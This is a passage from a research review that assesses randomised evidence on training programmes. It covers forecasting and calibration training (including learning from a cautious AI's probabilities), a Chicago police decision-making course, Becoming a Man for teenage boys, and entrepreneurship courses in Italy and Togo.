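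The project's researchers later compared trained and untrained forecasters in all four years. Probability training improved Brier scores by 10 percent in the first year, 12 in the second, 6 in the third and 7 in the fourth. The published averages for the fourth year show the untrained group ahead, but this is probably a misprint, because the surrounding text reports a gain. By a rough calculation, these gains amount to a d of between 0.3 and 0.6, which is at least as large as the average effect of debiasing courses on written tests. The improvement in each forecast could still be tiny, because averaging over dozens of questions removes much of the luck and makes small differences between people easier to see.

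This comparison left out anyone who attempted 30 questions or fewer that year. If training affected who kept going, the remaining groups would no longer be fully comparable. The untrained group also wasn't given a different course to take, so trained forecasters may have felt more involved in the project. But they don't seem to have worked harder. In the fourth year, trained forecasters reported spending 3.7 hours a week on forecasting, compared with 4.1 hours for the untrained group.

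It is unclear which parts of the course helped. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick the principles they had used when they explained a forecast. Forecasts that drew on a reference class were more accurate. Forecasts that came with a post-mortem, a review of what went wrong, were less accurate, probably because people write post-mortems after doing badly. The ticks therefore can't show that any one principle caused the gain. By the third year the course also covered political science, such as working out the motives of the key players, but using those lessons was not associated with better scores.

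Experience did surprisingly little. Forecasters who returned for another year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers.

### The advantage of starting late

Forecasters could choose their questions and their moment, and this freedom makes the scores hard to interpret.

The plain Brier score, on which lower is better, covers only the days on which a person has a forecast in place, so it can make someone who starts late look more accurate than an equally informed person who starts early. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and the event eventually happens. The available evidence supports a forecast of 60 percent for the first 90 days, and news on day 91 raises it to 95 percent. Two people read the same newspapers and draw the same conclusions. One forecasts from the first day and scores 0.32 on each of the first 90 days and 0.005 on each of the last ten, for an average of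 0.29. The other starts on day 91 and gets an almost perfect score of 0.005.

Mellers and colleagues were aware of this problem and compared each score with other people's scores on the same question, so nobody could gain by choosing questions that were easy for everyone. People could still gain by choosing questions they knew a lot about. The researchers also adjusted for when people made their first forecast and how often they updated it, and training still had a significant effect. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which Tetlock co-wrote, also lists training among the key predictors of accuracy for 743 of the forecasters. Its scoring partly allowed for late starts by giving people the average score for the days they missed.

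In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) used item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates people's ability from their answers while allowing for the difficulty of each question. The models that best fitted the first two years of the tournament also accounted for extraneous factors, such as which questions people chose to answer and when. After this adjustment, the effects of training and teamwork on ability shrank, disappeared or in some cases reversed.

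This result is weaker evidence against the training than it may seem. The project assigned training at random, so if trained people waited or chose familiar questions more often, the cause was either chance or the training itself. If the training created these habits, adjusting for them removes part of its effect. Testing a study-skills course by comparing only students who had studied for the same number of hours would have the same problem.

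Some of the training's effect seems to have come from changed habits. In the first year, trained forecasters made more forecasts per question, which accounted for roughly a sixth of their advantage.

### A score that counts the missing days

Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, kept the Brier score but changed how it treats time. On a yes/no question, they gave people 0.5 for each day without a forecast, the same as for answering 50 percent. They also gave later days more weight, on the grounds that forecasting gets easier as information accumulates, so a late mistake is less excusable. In the simplest version, the weight is the number of days since the question opened:

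time-weighted score = sum of (day number × that day's Brier score) / sum of day numbers

In the 100-day example, the early starter now scores 0.26 and the late starter 0.41, so the ranking reverses.

Schuler and colleagues applied this and several other scores to all four years of the tournament, covering 9,694 forecasters. Training had a small association with better plain Brier scores, but no detectable association with any score that accounted for missing days, including the one that fills them with the average.

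The study tested 29 variables at once and used a very strict standard of evidence to avoid false positives, so it could easily have missed a small benefit. The argument for the new time-weighted score also depends partly on a simulation in which more skilled forecasters tend to start earlier. Without that link, the score was no better than the plain one at identifying skill.

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) also analyzes data from this tournament, mainly to test whether a language model can judge the quality of forecasters' written reasoning. An appendix compares the accuracy of 214 people who had received probability training with that of 199 who had not. All of them were new to the tournament in its second, third or fourth year. As in the 2015 article, each person was given a typical score from other people for the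 days before their first forecast.

Trained and untrained newcomers were almost equally accurate (d = 0.01). Trained people seemed to do better in the second year (d = 0.34), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15), and it was small in the later years. By a rough calculation, the pooled result is compatible with a true effect from about −0.2 to 0.2. At least for newcomers on this score, that would rule out gains as large as those in the four-year comparison, but not smaller ones.

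The training changed how people explained their forecasts. Trained newcomers wrote longer explanations (an average of 42.5 words against 29) and used more statistical reasoning and more facts, even after allowing for length. They evidently learned the lesson and applied it, at least in their explanations. Of the five steps from lesson to outcome, they seem to have got as far as noticing that the lesson applied, but their results were not measurably better.

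All three reanalyses use the same tournament, so they are not three independent failures to find an effect. They do show that the size of the gain depends heavily on how researchers score late starts and which participants they include.

### Is waiting a skill?

Mellers replied to Hauenstein and colleagues in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, the abstract of a research proposal. She argues that choosing questions and timing forecasts "are not bugs but features or skills that accurate forecasters must have". On this view, someone who skips a question about Syria because they know nothing about the country is showing good judgment, and a statistical model that removes the effect of such choices leaves out part of the skill it should measure.

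People have good reason to be selective about which questions they answer when they can choose. An investor can decline to bet on a company they don't understand, and a manager can sometimes put off a decision until they have more information. In the third year, the tournament's trainers added advice to select the right questions to answer. That advice can't explain the results from the first two years, which are the ones Hauenstein and colleagues examined.

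But many decisions can't be delayed. The shop owner has to set a price this week, before seeing what the rival does, so a forecast that becomes accurate only after the rival responds is useless. Waiting can also improve a forecaster's score without helping anyone, as it does for the late starter in the 100-day example. The adjusted scores, despite their faults, are probably a better measure of whether a course in probability would improve a decision someone has to make today.

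Mellers has proposed an experiment with Hauenstein and colleagues to settle the matter. Everyone would forecast the same events over the same period, and the researchers would vary whether people had probability training and whether they worked in teams. The experiment would be an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents run a study together and agree on the test before they know the answer. The Mack Institute at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School lists the experiment as a funded research proposal, but no results seem to be public yet.

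If training helped in that experiment, question choice and timing could not be the reason. If it didn't help, Mellers could still argue that training works by improving people's choices about what to forecast and when, since the design would not let them make those choices. Researchers could test how much of the gain depends on this freedom by letting another group of trained and untrained people choose their own questions and timing.

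### Learning to be less sure

A narrower aim is to teach calibration, which is only one part of accuracy. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, somebody who forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't tell wet days from dry ones. Statisticians call that missing ability resolution, and the Brier score combines the two:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

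Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens, so forecasters can't change it. Mellers and colleagues found that their training improved both calibration and resolution.

Calibration training usually combines expert instruction with personal feedback and takes a long time, according to the introduction to *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026). A teacher often needs 100 or more judgments to estimate how badly calibrated a person is. Suppose someone says she is 90 percent sure of each of ten answers, and seven are right. A perfectly calibrated person would get seven or fewer right about 7 percent of the time, so she may just have been unlucky. If she gets 70 out of 100, bad luck is no longer a plausible explanation. One wrong answer doesn't show that 90 percent was too high, which helps explain why telling people the right answer after each question doesn't improve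 their calibration.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, released in November 2026, tested whether people could learn calibration by seeing an AI system's predictions. The researchers recruited 300 online volunteers to estimate the probability that white blood cells shown in images were blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. The volunteers first judged 100 images and learned the true answer after each one. They then judged another 100, and after each one they saw the prediction of an AI model that was right about 94 percent of the time. In the final test, they were shown neither the true answers nor the AI's predictions.

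Everyone saw predictions from the same model, but the researchers randomly varied the format. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too close to 50 percent given its accuracy. Another saw probabilities corrected to match that accuracy, so most were close to 0 or 100 percent. The last group saw only the words "blast" or "non-blast".

At the start, people were right about 70 percent of the time, yet nearly half their answers were at most 10 percent or at least 90 percent. Only those who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while it stayed about the same in the other two groups. (These figures count only one of the two gaps in the Brier score.)

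Half the cells were blasts, so the uncertainty component was 0.25. This group's resolution rose from 0.058 at first to about 0.068 in the final test.

Before: 0.25 + 0.063 − 0.058 ≈ 0.26

After: 0.25 + 0.041 − 0.068 ≈ 0.22

Someone who answered 50 percent to every image would score 0.25. The participants started slightly worse than that, because their overconfidence outweighed what they could tell from the images, and finished somewhat better.

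About two thirds of the improvement came from calibration. Resolution rose a little, but not clearly more than in the other groups, and all three groups became slightly better at classifying cells. People who saw the cautious model had mostly learned to be less sure about all the cells, not to recognize which ones were hard to judge.

Whether the method helps therefore depends on the learner. Watching a cautious model helped these beginners because they were much too confident, but it might make an expert who is already too hesitant worse. The researchers suggest adapting the AI's display to each learner, but they have not tested this. Most people finished the experiment in about an hour, and it is unknown whether they were still less overconfident the next day or became less overconfident about anything other than blood cells.

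## Does training people to reconsider first impressions change what they do?

Two programmes in Chicago, one for police officers and one for teenage boys, taught people to question their first impression of a confrontation. In randomised trials, trained officers used force less often, and police arrested fewer of the boys who took part. The effects were large in percentage terms but imprecisely estimated, and some faded within a year.

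People often fail to apply a lesson in a new situation because they don't notice that it's relevant. Both programmes made the relevance easier to notice by linking the lesson to a recognisable moment, when somebody seems to be challenging them.

### Sixteen hours of practice

In *A Cognitive View of Policing*, Dube, MacArthur and Shah (2025) tested a police course called Situational Decision-making. They give the example of a teenager who throws a bottle into the street and runs when an officer shouts. The boy may have run because he was scared, but the officer may assume that he has done something worse than littering, chase him and arrest him for obstruction.

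The course had four four-hour sessions, usually several weeks apart, each planned for 16 officers and four trainers. Most police training takes place in one block of several hours or over a day or two, according to the University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Situational Decision-Making (Sit-D)*. The gaps between sessions gave officers time to try the lessons on duty and discuss the results when they came back.

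Officers learned a five-step decision framework. In the first two steps, they recognise and calm their own reaction. In the rest, they look for more than one explanation of what they are seeing and more than one way to respond, then think through the consequences of each response, which is close to second-order thinking. Trainers also described "thinking traps", such as assuming the worst, taking other people's behaviour personally, and confirmation bias.

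Most of these ideas can be stated briefly, but the officers spent much of their time practising them. They did breathing exercises while listening to chaotic radio calls, including one from the night in 2016 when a gunman ambushed police in Dallas. They described scenes as a camera would record them, without guessing at anyone's motives. They also watched videos of ambiguous situations, privately wrote down their explanations, and then compared them.

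Reconsidering a first impression can lead an officer to do more, as well as less. In one video, a young woman paces barefoot in the snow outside a flat. A man comes out, tells the officer that she is his girlfriend's sister and he is looking after her, and takes her back inside. In the real case behind the video, she had been kidnapped and sexually assaulted.

Each officer also went through about 12 exercises in a simulator, where a trainer controlled the replies of life-sized people on a screen. Afterwards, trainers asked what the officer had thought was happening, what the evidence was, and what else could have explained it. Dube told UChicago News, in *Unique program uses behavioral science to help train police*, that officers need to practise thinking of other possibilities because it is easy in a calm situation but difficult under high stress.

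### Four months on patrol

Dube and colleagues randomly assigned 1,059 of 2,070 Chicago officers to the course. Every officer had to complete 32 hours of training that year, so the other 1,011 took different courses. They could choose from more than 100, according to J-PAL's *A Cognitive Training to Improve Police Decision-Making* (2025). Extra attention or time away from patrol is therefore unlikely to explain the results. The comparison includes everyone assigned to the course, even the minority who missed much of it.

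Over the next four months, officers in the comparison group used non-lethal force 38 times a month per 1,000 officers. Those assigned to the course used it 29 times, or 23 percent less. They also made 23 percent fewer discretionary arrests, 28 compared with 37. These arrests, on charges such as disorderly conduct or disobeying an officer, often result from an officer's irritation. They make up only about 2 percent of all arrests, but the researchers had chosen them in advance as the kind the course was most likely to prevent.

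Both estimates are imprecise because force and discretionary arrests are rare. An average officer in the comparison group used force about once every 26 months. By a rough calculation, the true reduction in either outcome could be anywhere from almost half to almost zero (p = 0.051 for force and 0.048 for arrests).

Four months after the course, 1,696 officers from both groups took tests. In one, they watched a driver jump out of his car as soon as police stopped him and run to open a rear door. Small details showed that he was near a hospital. Among trained officers, 64 percent suggested that he might need help, compared with 58 percent of the comparison group, though trained officers didn't think of more explanations overall. In another test, officers looked at photographs of possible crimes. Trained officers remembered more of the details that conflicted with their conclusion, by about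 a tenth of a standard deviation.

These gains are similar in size to the 23 percent fall in the use of force, which by a rough calculation amounts to a d of about 0.09. The d is so small because most officers use no force in a typical four months, while a few use it more than once, so individual scores vary widely compared with the average. A small average change in how people think can evidently be worthwhile when it affects rare, serious events.

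### Were these better decisions?

Using less force is an improvement only if officers still use force when necessary and keep doing their work. In the simulator, trained officers were more likely to shoot when someone posed a deadly threat, but no more likely to shoot when there was no such threat. On patrol, they lost fewer days to injuries, and an index of their overall activity, including traffic stops, warrants and recovered guns, did not fall.

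That index also counts parking tickets, however, and one of its components, arrests outside the discretionary category, did fall, by 9 percent (p = 0.051). Whether this is good depends on which arrests officers stopped making. In an unplanned analysis, arrests for breaking municipal rules, such as those against littering or cycling on the pavement, fell by 35 percent, so at least some of the drop was in arrests for trivial offences.

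Total arrests of Black people fell by 11 percent, while arrests of other people didn't change significantly. The course covered race only briefly. Dube and colleagues suggest that officers who think more carefully in general may be less likely to act on stereotypes. That explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test why arrests fell.

Complaints against officers didn't change detectably either. That result is hard to interpret because complaints took five months on average to reach the records, and the data mixed complaints from the public with those from inside the department.

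### Does the course pay for itself?

The course cost $807 for each officer assigned to it, or $864 for each one who attended. Officers assigned to it took 0.6 days off a month because of injuries on duty, versus 1.2 in the comparison group. Over four months, they each took 2.3 fewer days off, and each day off cost about $462. The 2023 working paper estimates the saving at $1,062 per officer, and J-PAL's summary of the published article gives $1,057, both more than the course cost.

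Dube and colleagues didn't include injuries in the analysis plans they wrote beforehand. The trial's public registry entry lists injuries as a main outcome, but they registered the trial in July 2023, more than two years after the training ended. The fall in injuries is statistically the strongest field result (p = 0.001), so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but because the analysis was unplanned, it is a weaker basis for budget decisions than a planned result would be.

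The estimated difference between officers assigned to the course and the comparison group also varies over the following year. The table shows it for each third of that year.

| Monthly difference | Months 1–4 | Months 5–8 | Months 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of non-lethal force per 1,000 officers | −9.0 | 0.0 | −4.6 |
| Discretionary arrests per 1,000 officers | −8.4 | −9.2 | +0.5 |
| Days off for injury per officer | −0.58 | −0.10 | +0.33 |

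The benefit for injuries disappeared after four months. In the last four months, officers assigned to the course took more days off than the others, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Over the whole year, the estimates add up to a saving of about 1.4 days, or $645, which is less than the cost of the course.

The cost figure also leaves out officers' time, because both groups spent the same hours in training. A department that added these 16 hours to its existing courses would lose about two working days per officer, worth about another $920. The course may still be worth the money, since preventing an unnecessary arrest or a violent encounter has value beyond the police budget. But the claim that savings from fewer injuries alone cover the cost holds only for the first four months, and only if the course replaces other training.

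The effects on force and arrests also seem to have weakened, but it is unclear when. The estimated effect on force disappeared in the middle of the year and then partly returned, which probably reflects chance more than any real change in the officers. Neither effect differed significantly between the three periods. Over the full year, force was 12 percent lower and discretionary arrests 18 percent. Dube and colleagues recommend refresher sessions, which they estimate would cost $127 to $136 per officer.

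Ohio has since adopted the course statewide. Results for America's *Situational Decisionmaking (Sit-D)* (2025), an entry in a catalogue for local governments, describes the support for the course as "some evidence" from a single study, which is a fair summary.

### A ball in a closed fist

The police researchers drew on earlier work with teenagers. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow?*, Heller, Shah and colleagues (2017) report two trials of Becoming a Man, a programme for boys in poor Chicago neighbourhoods, and one trial of a related programme in a juvenile detention centre.

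In the first exercise in Becoming a Man, the boys form pairs and one boy holds a ball in his fist. The other has 30 seconds to get it. Almost everyone tries to force the fist open. The group leader then asks why nobody asked for the ball, and the boys say that their partner would have refused or thought them weak. When the leader asks the partners, they usually say they would have handed it over, because "it's just a stupid ball".

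In the exercise, the boys learn that they wrongly predicted how another person would respond. They get this feedback within a minute, after they have acted on the prediction.

In some neighbourhoods, a boy who backs down may become an easy target, so fighting back can be a sensible habit. But it gets him into trouble if he reacts to a teacher telling him to be quiet as he would to a threat on the street. The programme aims to help boys distinguish these situations, rather than telling them never to fight. Its staff report that a few boys need to stand up for themselves more often.

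The first trial covered 2,740 boys in 18 schools in 2009–10 and offered 27 weekly one-hour sessions, with after-school sports for some. The second covered 2,064 boys in nine schools and offered up to 45 sessions over two years. About half the boys offered a place in either trial came to at least one session. In the first trial, those who came attended 13 sessions on average.

Heller and colleagues estimated the effect on boys who took part. They compared all the boys offered a place with all those who weren't, then scaled up the difference to account for boys who never came. This avoids comparing keen boys with reluctant ones, but it assumes that the offer itself had no effect on boys who stayed away.

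During the first trial, participation reduced arrests by 28 percent and arrests for violent crime by 45 percent. By the second year of the second trial, the reductions were 35 and 50 percent. Some of the individual estimates are imprecise, but the two trials produced similar results, and the main effects held up reasonably well when the researchers combined the trials.

Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, because boys who had learned to stay calm might talk their way out of arrest more often. If that explained the results, arrests for disorderly conduct and disobeying police officers in particular should have fallen, but they didn't change in either trial.

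### After the sessions stopped

In the first trial, the effect on schooling lasted beyond the programme year, but the effect on arrests did not. Participation raised an index of grades, attendance and enrolment by 0.14 standard deviations during the programme and by 0.19 in the following year. It also seems to have raised the share of boys who graduated on time from 38 to 45 percent (p < 0.10). Other ways of counting graduates give gains of 6 to 9 percentage points, depending mainly on what researchers assume about boys who moved to other school districts.

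It isn't clear why one benefit faded and the other persisted. It may be that avoiding a fight takes a fresh effort each time, whereas a boy who passes his courses one year finds it easier to stay in school the next. If so, a training course that changes behaviour only temporarily could still have lasting value, as long as it reaches people when their choices have long-term consequences.

The programmes cost less than $2,000 per participant, and sometimes much less. Heller and colleagues estimate that the reduction in crime during the first trial was worth between five and 30 times the cost. The range is wide because it depends on how much one values preventing a violent crime.

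The effect on behaviour lasted longer at the detention centre. A federal court had ordered reforms there, including twice-daily group sessions about thinking before acting, but a legal dispute with the staff union halted the reforms when only half the living units had adopted them. For more than a year, the researchers used a lottery to steer new arrivals towards either reformed or unreformed units. Youths who had lived in a reformed unit were 16 percentage points less likely to return within 18 months of leaving, a reduction of 21 percent.

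This estimate is less certain than it looks because many youths, for safety and practical reasons, did not go where the lottery sent them. The lottery changed the type of unit for only about one in four. The two groups it assigned differed by about four percentage points, which the researchers scaled up to 16 to account for this. The reformed units also rewarded good behaviour and required better-educated staff. But the rewards stopped when a youth left, so they probably don't explain a difference that lasted 18 months.

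### Which part of the training worked?

The police course and the programmes for young people share features that a typical article on mental models lacks. Each dealt with one type of situation that has its own warning sign, such as anger or a feeling of disrespect, and each gave people practice in something close to the real situation. Even in the detention centre, where there were no games or simulators, youths had to write a "thinking report" whenever staff sent them to their cells for misbehaving.

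The programs also took many hours. The police course lasted 16 hours, and boys in the second school trial attended an average of 38 sessions over two years. No trial varied the hours or the amount of practice, so we can't tell how much of either is necessary.

Both groups of researchers think people improved because they learned to reconsider their first impressions. To test this, Heller and colleagues had about half the boys in the second school trial play a game in which they could retaliate against a classmate who seemed to have treated them badly. Boys from the programme took 80 percent longer to decide, but retaliated about as much as the others. That fits a programme that teaches boys to stop and think without telling them what to conclude.

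The police results complicate this explanation. Dube and colleagues expected trained officers to take longer over the photographs too, but the officers decided slightly faster. The researchers suggest that the officers had already considered both explanations of the scene while looking at it, which is possible, but the researchers proposed this after seeing the result. "Slow down" is probably too simple a summary of what people learned.

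Emotional control could also account for part of the effect. Officers and boys both practised breathing exercises, and the police course aimed to prevent arrests that officers make when they are annoyed. A calmer officer might make fewer of these arrests without considering other explanations. A trial could separate the two effects by teaching all participants to calm down and only half of them to look for other explanations.

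Mentoring is another possible explanation for the boys' results. They spent an hour a week with an adult who often came from a similar neighbourhood, and losing this support could explain why the effect on arrests ended when the sessions did. Surveys gave no sign that mentoring, persistence or social skills explained the results, but fewer than half the boys in the first trial answered them. Sport is a less likely explanation, because attendance at sports sessions in the second trial fell by 80 percent between the first year and the second, while the effect on violent-crime arrests grew by more than half.

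Money may also matter. Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan tested cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people examine and change habitual thoughts, with adults in Liberia. Both Chicago programmes borrowed from this therapy. The Liberian lessons included anger management and self-discipline. According to Heller and colleagues, the programme succeeded, especially when participants also received cash. Cash therefore can't fully explain its success, but people may find it easier to act on a lesson about self-control when they are less desperate for money.

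## Do founders taught to test their ideas run better businesses?

Founders who learned to test their business ideas as scientists test theories dropped more of them than founders who took an otherwise similar course. Their average revenue was also higher, but that estimate depends heavily on a few firms. The evidence is stronger for a different course, in personal initiative, which raised the profits of small firms in Togo.

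### Fifty interviews about tattoos

A group of management researchers, many of them at Bocconi University in Milan, call their decision framework the "scientific approach". Founders set out a theory, form hypotheses, test them and evaluate the results, then decide whether to continue, change direction or stop. VoxEU, a website where economists explain their research, illustrates the approach with Inkdome, an Italian start-up that planned a search engine for finding tattoo artists.

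A founder begins with a theory of why customers would want the product, then breaks it into hypotheses that could be false. Inkdome, which planned a search engine for tattooists, had four hypotheses. Tattooed people go to different tattooists, they look for them online, the search takes time, and they find all the information they need online. The founders decided to launch only if all four passed a 60 percent threshold, then interviewed 50 potential customers. The first three passed, but the last failed because people lacked information about which tattooists were reliable. Inkdome abandoned the search engine and, after a similar test, decided to invest in an online service that advises people on choosing a tattooist.

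Founders who choose a threshold before a test will find it harder to explain away a bad result than founders who ask "Do you like our idea?", because almost any reply to that question can be taken as encouragement. Testing hypotheses separately also shows which part of a plan is wrong. *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes* (Coali, Gambardella and Novelli, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a laundry service in Milan. A survey might show that working couples want longer hours but would prefer home delivery to a collection point, so the founder could keep the longer hours and change only the collection point.

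Fifty interviews are still a small sample. If a hypothesis were true of only half of all customers, it would pass a 60 percent threshold by luck about one time in ten.

### What did the comparison group learn?

The first trial covered 116 Italian start-ups. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision-Making* (Camuffo, Cordova and Gambardella, 2017), the working paper for a 2020 journal article, reports that both groups received ten sessions on getting market feedback and judging whether an idea was feasible. The comparison group followed its own intuitions about how to assess ideas, according to the Innovation Growth Lab's trial database.

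For example, both groups learned to use the business model canvas, a one-page chart of nine parts of a business, such as its customers, partners and costs. The comparison founders filled it in to get an overview of their business. The trained founders also had to explain why the parts would create value together and turn that explanation into hypotheses. Later, both groups learned to run interviews and surveys, but only the trained founders had to use them to test specific hypotheses.

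In the later trials, each instructor taught both kinds of class, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to a gifted teacher or the attention of a business school. But the trials can't show whether either course is better than no course.

Over about a year, 24 of the 59 trained start-ups gave up, compared with 20 of the other 57. The trained start-ups radically changed direction 26 times, and the others did so 12 times. Nine of the trained start-ups and eight of the others earned revenue.

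### One finding gets stronger and another disappears

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, combined the first trial with three new ones, totalling 759 firms. They followed firms for up to 16 months, or nine in London. The table shows the estimated effect of the training in each trial. A change of direction counts only if a firm made a major change to what it offered or whom it served. Asterisks mark statistically significant results (p < 0.05).

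| Trial | Firms | Dropped the idea (percentage points) | Changes of direction per firm | Revenue per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 | +0.26* | +€10,799 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6* | +0.01 | +€1,517 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 | −0.47 | +€3,254* |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7* | −0.04 | +€12,228 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8* | −0.05 | +€6,999* |

The effect on dropping ideas was weak in the first trial but clear overall. About a third of all firms dropped their idea, so a difference of ten percentage points is large. Trained founders also dropped theirs nearly three weeks earlier on average.

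In the first trial, training led firms to change direction more often, but this did not happen in any of the new trials. Camuffo and colleagues now propose that training makes changes more focused. Trained firms were 8.3 percentage points more likely to change direction exactly once and 3.7 points less likely to change more than twice. The effects on changing twice and on never changing were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

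This revised finding needs to be tested in a new study. Only about 6 percent of firms changed direction more than twice, and trained firms may have done so less often partly because more of them had already stopped. The researchers also developed their explanation after they had the results. They suggest that training makes people search more efficiently, which should lead them to drop fewer ideas, and makes them more doubtful, which should lead them to drop more. Because these effects work in opposite directions, the explanation could have fit either result.

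FORRT's *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the 2024 study as a successful replication of the first trial. The study replicated the finding on dropping ideas but not the one on the number of changes, which was the clearer of the two in the first trial.

The training changed how founders reasoned. Research assistants phoned them about once a month, asked open questions about their decisions, and scored how much the founders used theories and tests on a scale from 0 to 5. The founders didn't know they were being scored. Training raised the average score by 0.32 points (a d of about 0.26), which matches the average effect of debiasing courses on written tests.

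### How much more did they earn?

Across the four trials, trained firms earned an average of €6,999 more than comparison firms (p = 0.030). A rough calculation from the p-value suggests the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about €700 to €13,300.

Even this range is probably too narrow. Many firms earned nothing, the average was €15,754, and one firm earned €1.49 million. With about 380 firms in each group, that one firm adds roughly €3,900 to its group's average. If chance had put it in the other group and it earned the same amount, the difference between the groups would have shifted by about €7,800, more than the estimated gain.

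Revenue varied so much between firms (a standard deviation of €83,052) that two groups of this size would typically differ by about €6,000 by chance. Camuffo and colleagues' margin is about half that because they calculated it from the variation between classes rather than between individual firms. That method can understate uncertainty when there are few classes. If the margin is calculated from individual firms, a gap of €7,000 could easily be due to chance. All four estimates are positive, which is mildly encouraging, but about 85 percent of the combined gain comes from the first Milan trial and the London trial, and neither result is significant by itself.

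SDA Bocconi's *The science of navigating business uncertainty*, a summary from the business school where several of the researchers work, reports that among the top quarter of firms by revenue, trained firms earned €28,000 more. This is probably the same effect as the average gain of €7,000 across all firms, divided among fewer firms. If the top quarter earns nearly all the revenue, both averages correspond to the same total gain.

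### Were the dropped ideas bad ones?

Dropping an idea is a success only if the idea wasn't worth pursuing. In their original argument, the researchers assumed that trained founders would judge this better.

VoxEU sets out the argument with an idea that costs €1.15 to pursue and will be worth −€1, €1 or €3. A founder can shut the firm instead of bearing the loss, so the worst outcome counts as zero. Suppose an untrained founder gives the three outcomes probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 percent, while a trained founder is surer of the middle one and gives 5, 90 and 5 percent. (These probabilities are made up.) Each then works out what the idea is worth:

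Untrained: 0.25 × €0 + 0.50 × €1 + 0.25 × €3 = €1.25

Trained: 0.05 × €0 + 0.90 × €1 + 0.05 × €3 = €1.05

The untrained founder invests, while the trained one drops the idea. Dropping it saves money if the trained founder's probabilities are more accurate, but otherwise the trained founder passes up a good investment. VoxEU concedes that a naive founder might produce breakthroughs that the method would screen out.

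Founders can also abandon an idea on very little evidence. One of the founders of Osense, a start-up in the programme, told Harvard Business Review that they realised after five interviews that their plan for renting out people's belongings wouldn't work. If 30 percent of people wanted such a service, a set of five interviews would include none of them about one time in six. The founders went on to do about 25 interviews, which is a better check.

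Coali and colleagues investigated whether trained founders were too critical, using the 382 projects from the second Milan trial and the Turin trial. Two consultants rated the original pitches without knowing which training each founder had received. The ideas that trained founders dropped scored no higher than those that other founders dropped. But the ratings didn't clearly differ between dropped and surviving ideas, or between projects that later attracted outside money and those that didn't, so they may have been too crude to show whether trained founders were dropping good ideas.

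Outside funding is not much more informative. About 12 percent of the trained founders and 7 percent of the others received it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among surviving projects, the figures were 20 and 10 percent, but trained founders had dropped more projects, so this comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups. Only one dropped project in each group had received funding. Comparing the revenue of surviving projects has the same problem. When Coali and colleagues allowed for the missing firms, the possible effects of training on revenue ranged from a loss of about €3,000 to a gain of nearly €14,000.

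The best evidence comes from 2023, when the team found out what had become of the projects.

| | Trained founders | Comparison founders |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped within 66 weeks | 45.3% | 31.8% |
| Dropped by 2023 | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| Launched as a business by 2023 | 18.9% | 12.5% |

Slightly more projects survived in the trained group than in the comparison group, which suggests that trained founders didn't throw away many viable ideas. Most of the ideas that comparison founders kept for longer failed anyway, so trained founders seem to have dropped unworkable ideas sooner and saved time. They may have used that time to start other projects, since they reported starting an average of 0.81 by 2023, compared with 0.48 in the comparison group.

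The evidence that training produced more businesses is weaker. A rough calculation suggests that the true difference in launch rates could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 14 percentage points, although the difference was statistically significant after Coali and colleagues adjusted for founders' characteristics. They couldn't interview a hundred founders, more of whom were in the comparison group than in the trained group, and counted those founders' projects as launched if they found signs of them online. They also did not follow the analysis they had registered in advance, because they found simpler comparisons easier to interpret.

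Average revenue in 2022 depended heavily on a few firms. Among launched businesses with revenue figures, the average was €720,416 for the 21 in the trained group and €415,333 for the 13 in the other group. The median, the revenue of the firm in the middle, was €57,000 in the trained group and €100,000 in the other.

### Has anyone else tested the method?

Further trials exist, but the method's developers were involved in these too. In *Does a Theory-of-Value Add Value?* (2025), Agarwal, Bacco and colleagues, including Camuffo, Coali and Gambardella, randomly assigned agricultural entrepreneurs in Tanzania to a course on combining theory with evidence or a course on using evidence alone. The first group's businesses performed better, which suggests that founders benefit from working out why an idea should succeed, as well as from collecting data.

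*Making business model decisions like scientists* (Novelli and Spina, 2024), a study of 261 entrepreneurs, found that the benefits depend on how clearly a firm has already defined its strategy. More developed businesses gain more in the short run, according to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the London trial. Novelli and Spina also worked on the four-trial study.

No independent team seems to have published a trial of this training yet. Developers often have to run the first trials of their own method, since nobody else knows how to teach it. But they also make many choices about what to measure and how to analyse the results, and an independent team might choose differently.

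### Small firms in Togo

The firms in the Togo trial were already established, which makes their profits easier to compare. In *Teaching personal initiative beats traditional training in boosting small business*, Campos, Frese and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 1,500 small firms in Lomé, the capital, to three equal groups. One received conventional business training, one received training in personal initiative and one received no training. Both courses had 36 hours of classes over four weeks, followed by four monthly visits from a trainer.

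The conventional course taught accounting, marketing, managing staff and registering a business. The other course taught owners to look for opportunities, set goals, plan ahead, learn from setbacks and make their business different from its neighbours. They also practised raising money without a loan, for example by asking customers to pay in advance.

Over the next two and a half years, personal initiative training raised monthly profits by 30 percent, or about $60. Conventional training raised them by 11 percent, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two courses was statistically significant. Initiative training cost $756 per firm, so it paid for itself in about a year. Owners who took it introduced more new products and improved their ordinary business practices almost as much as owners who had studied those practices directly.

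The course also encouraged persistence, while the scientific approach made founders quicker to give up. These lessons may suit different situations. Many of the Italian founders had an untested idea and no revenue, while the typical business in Togo had been running for about a decade and already had customers.

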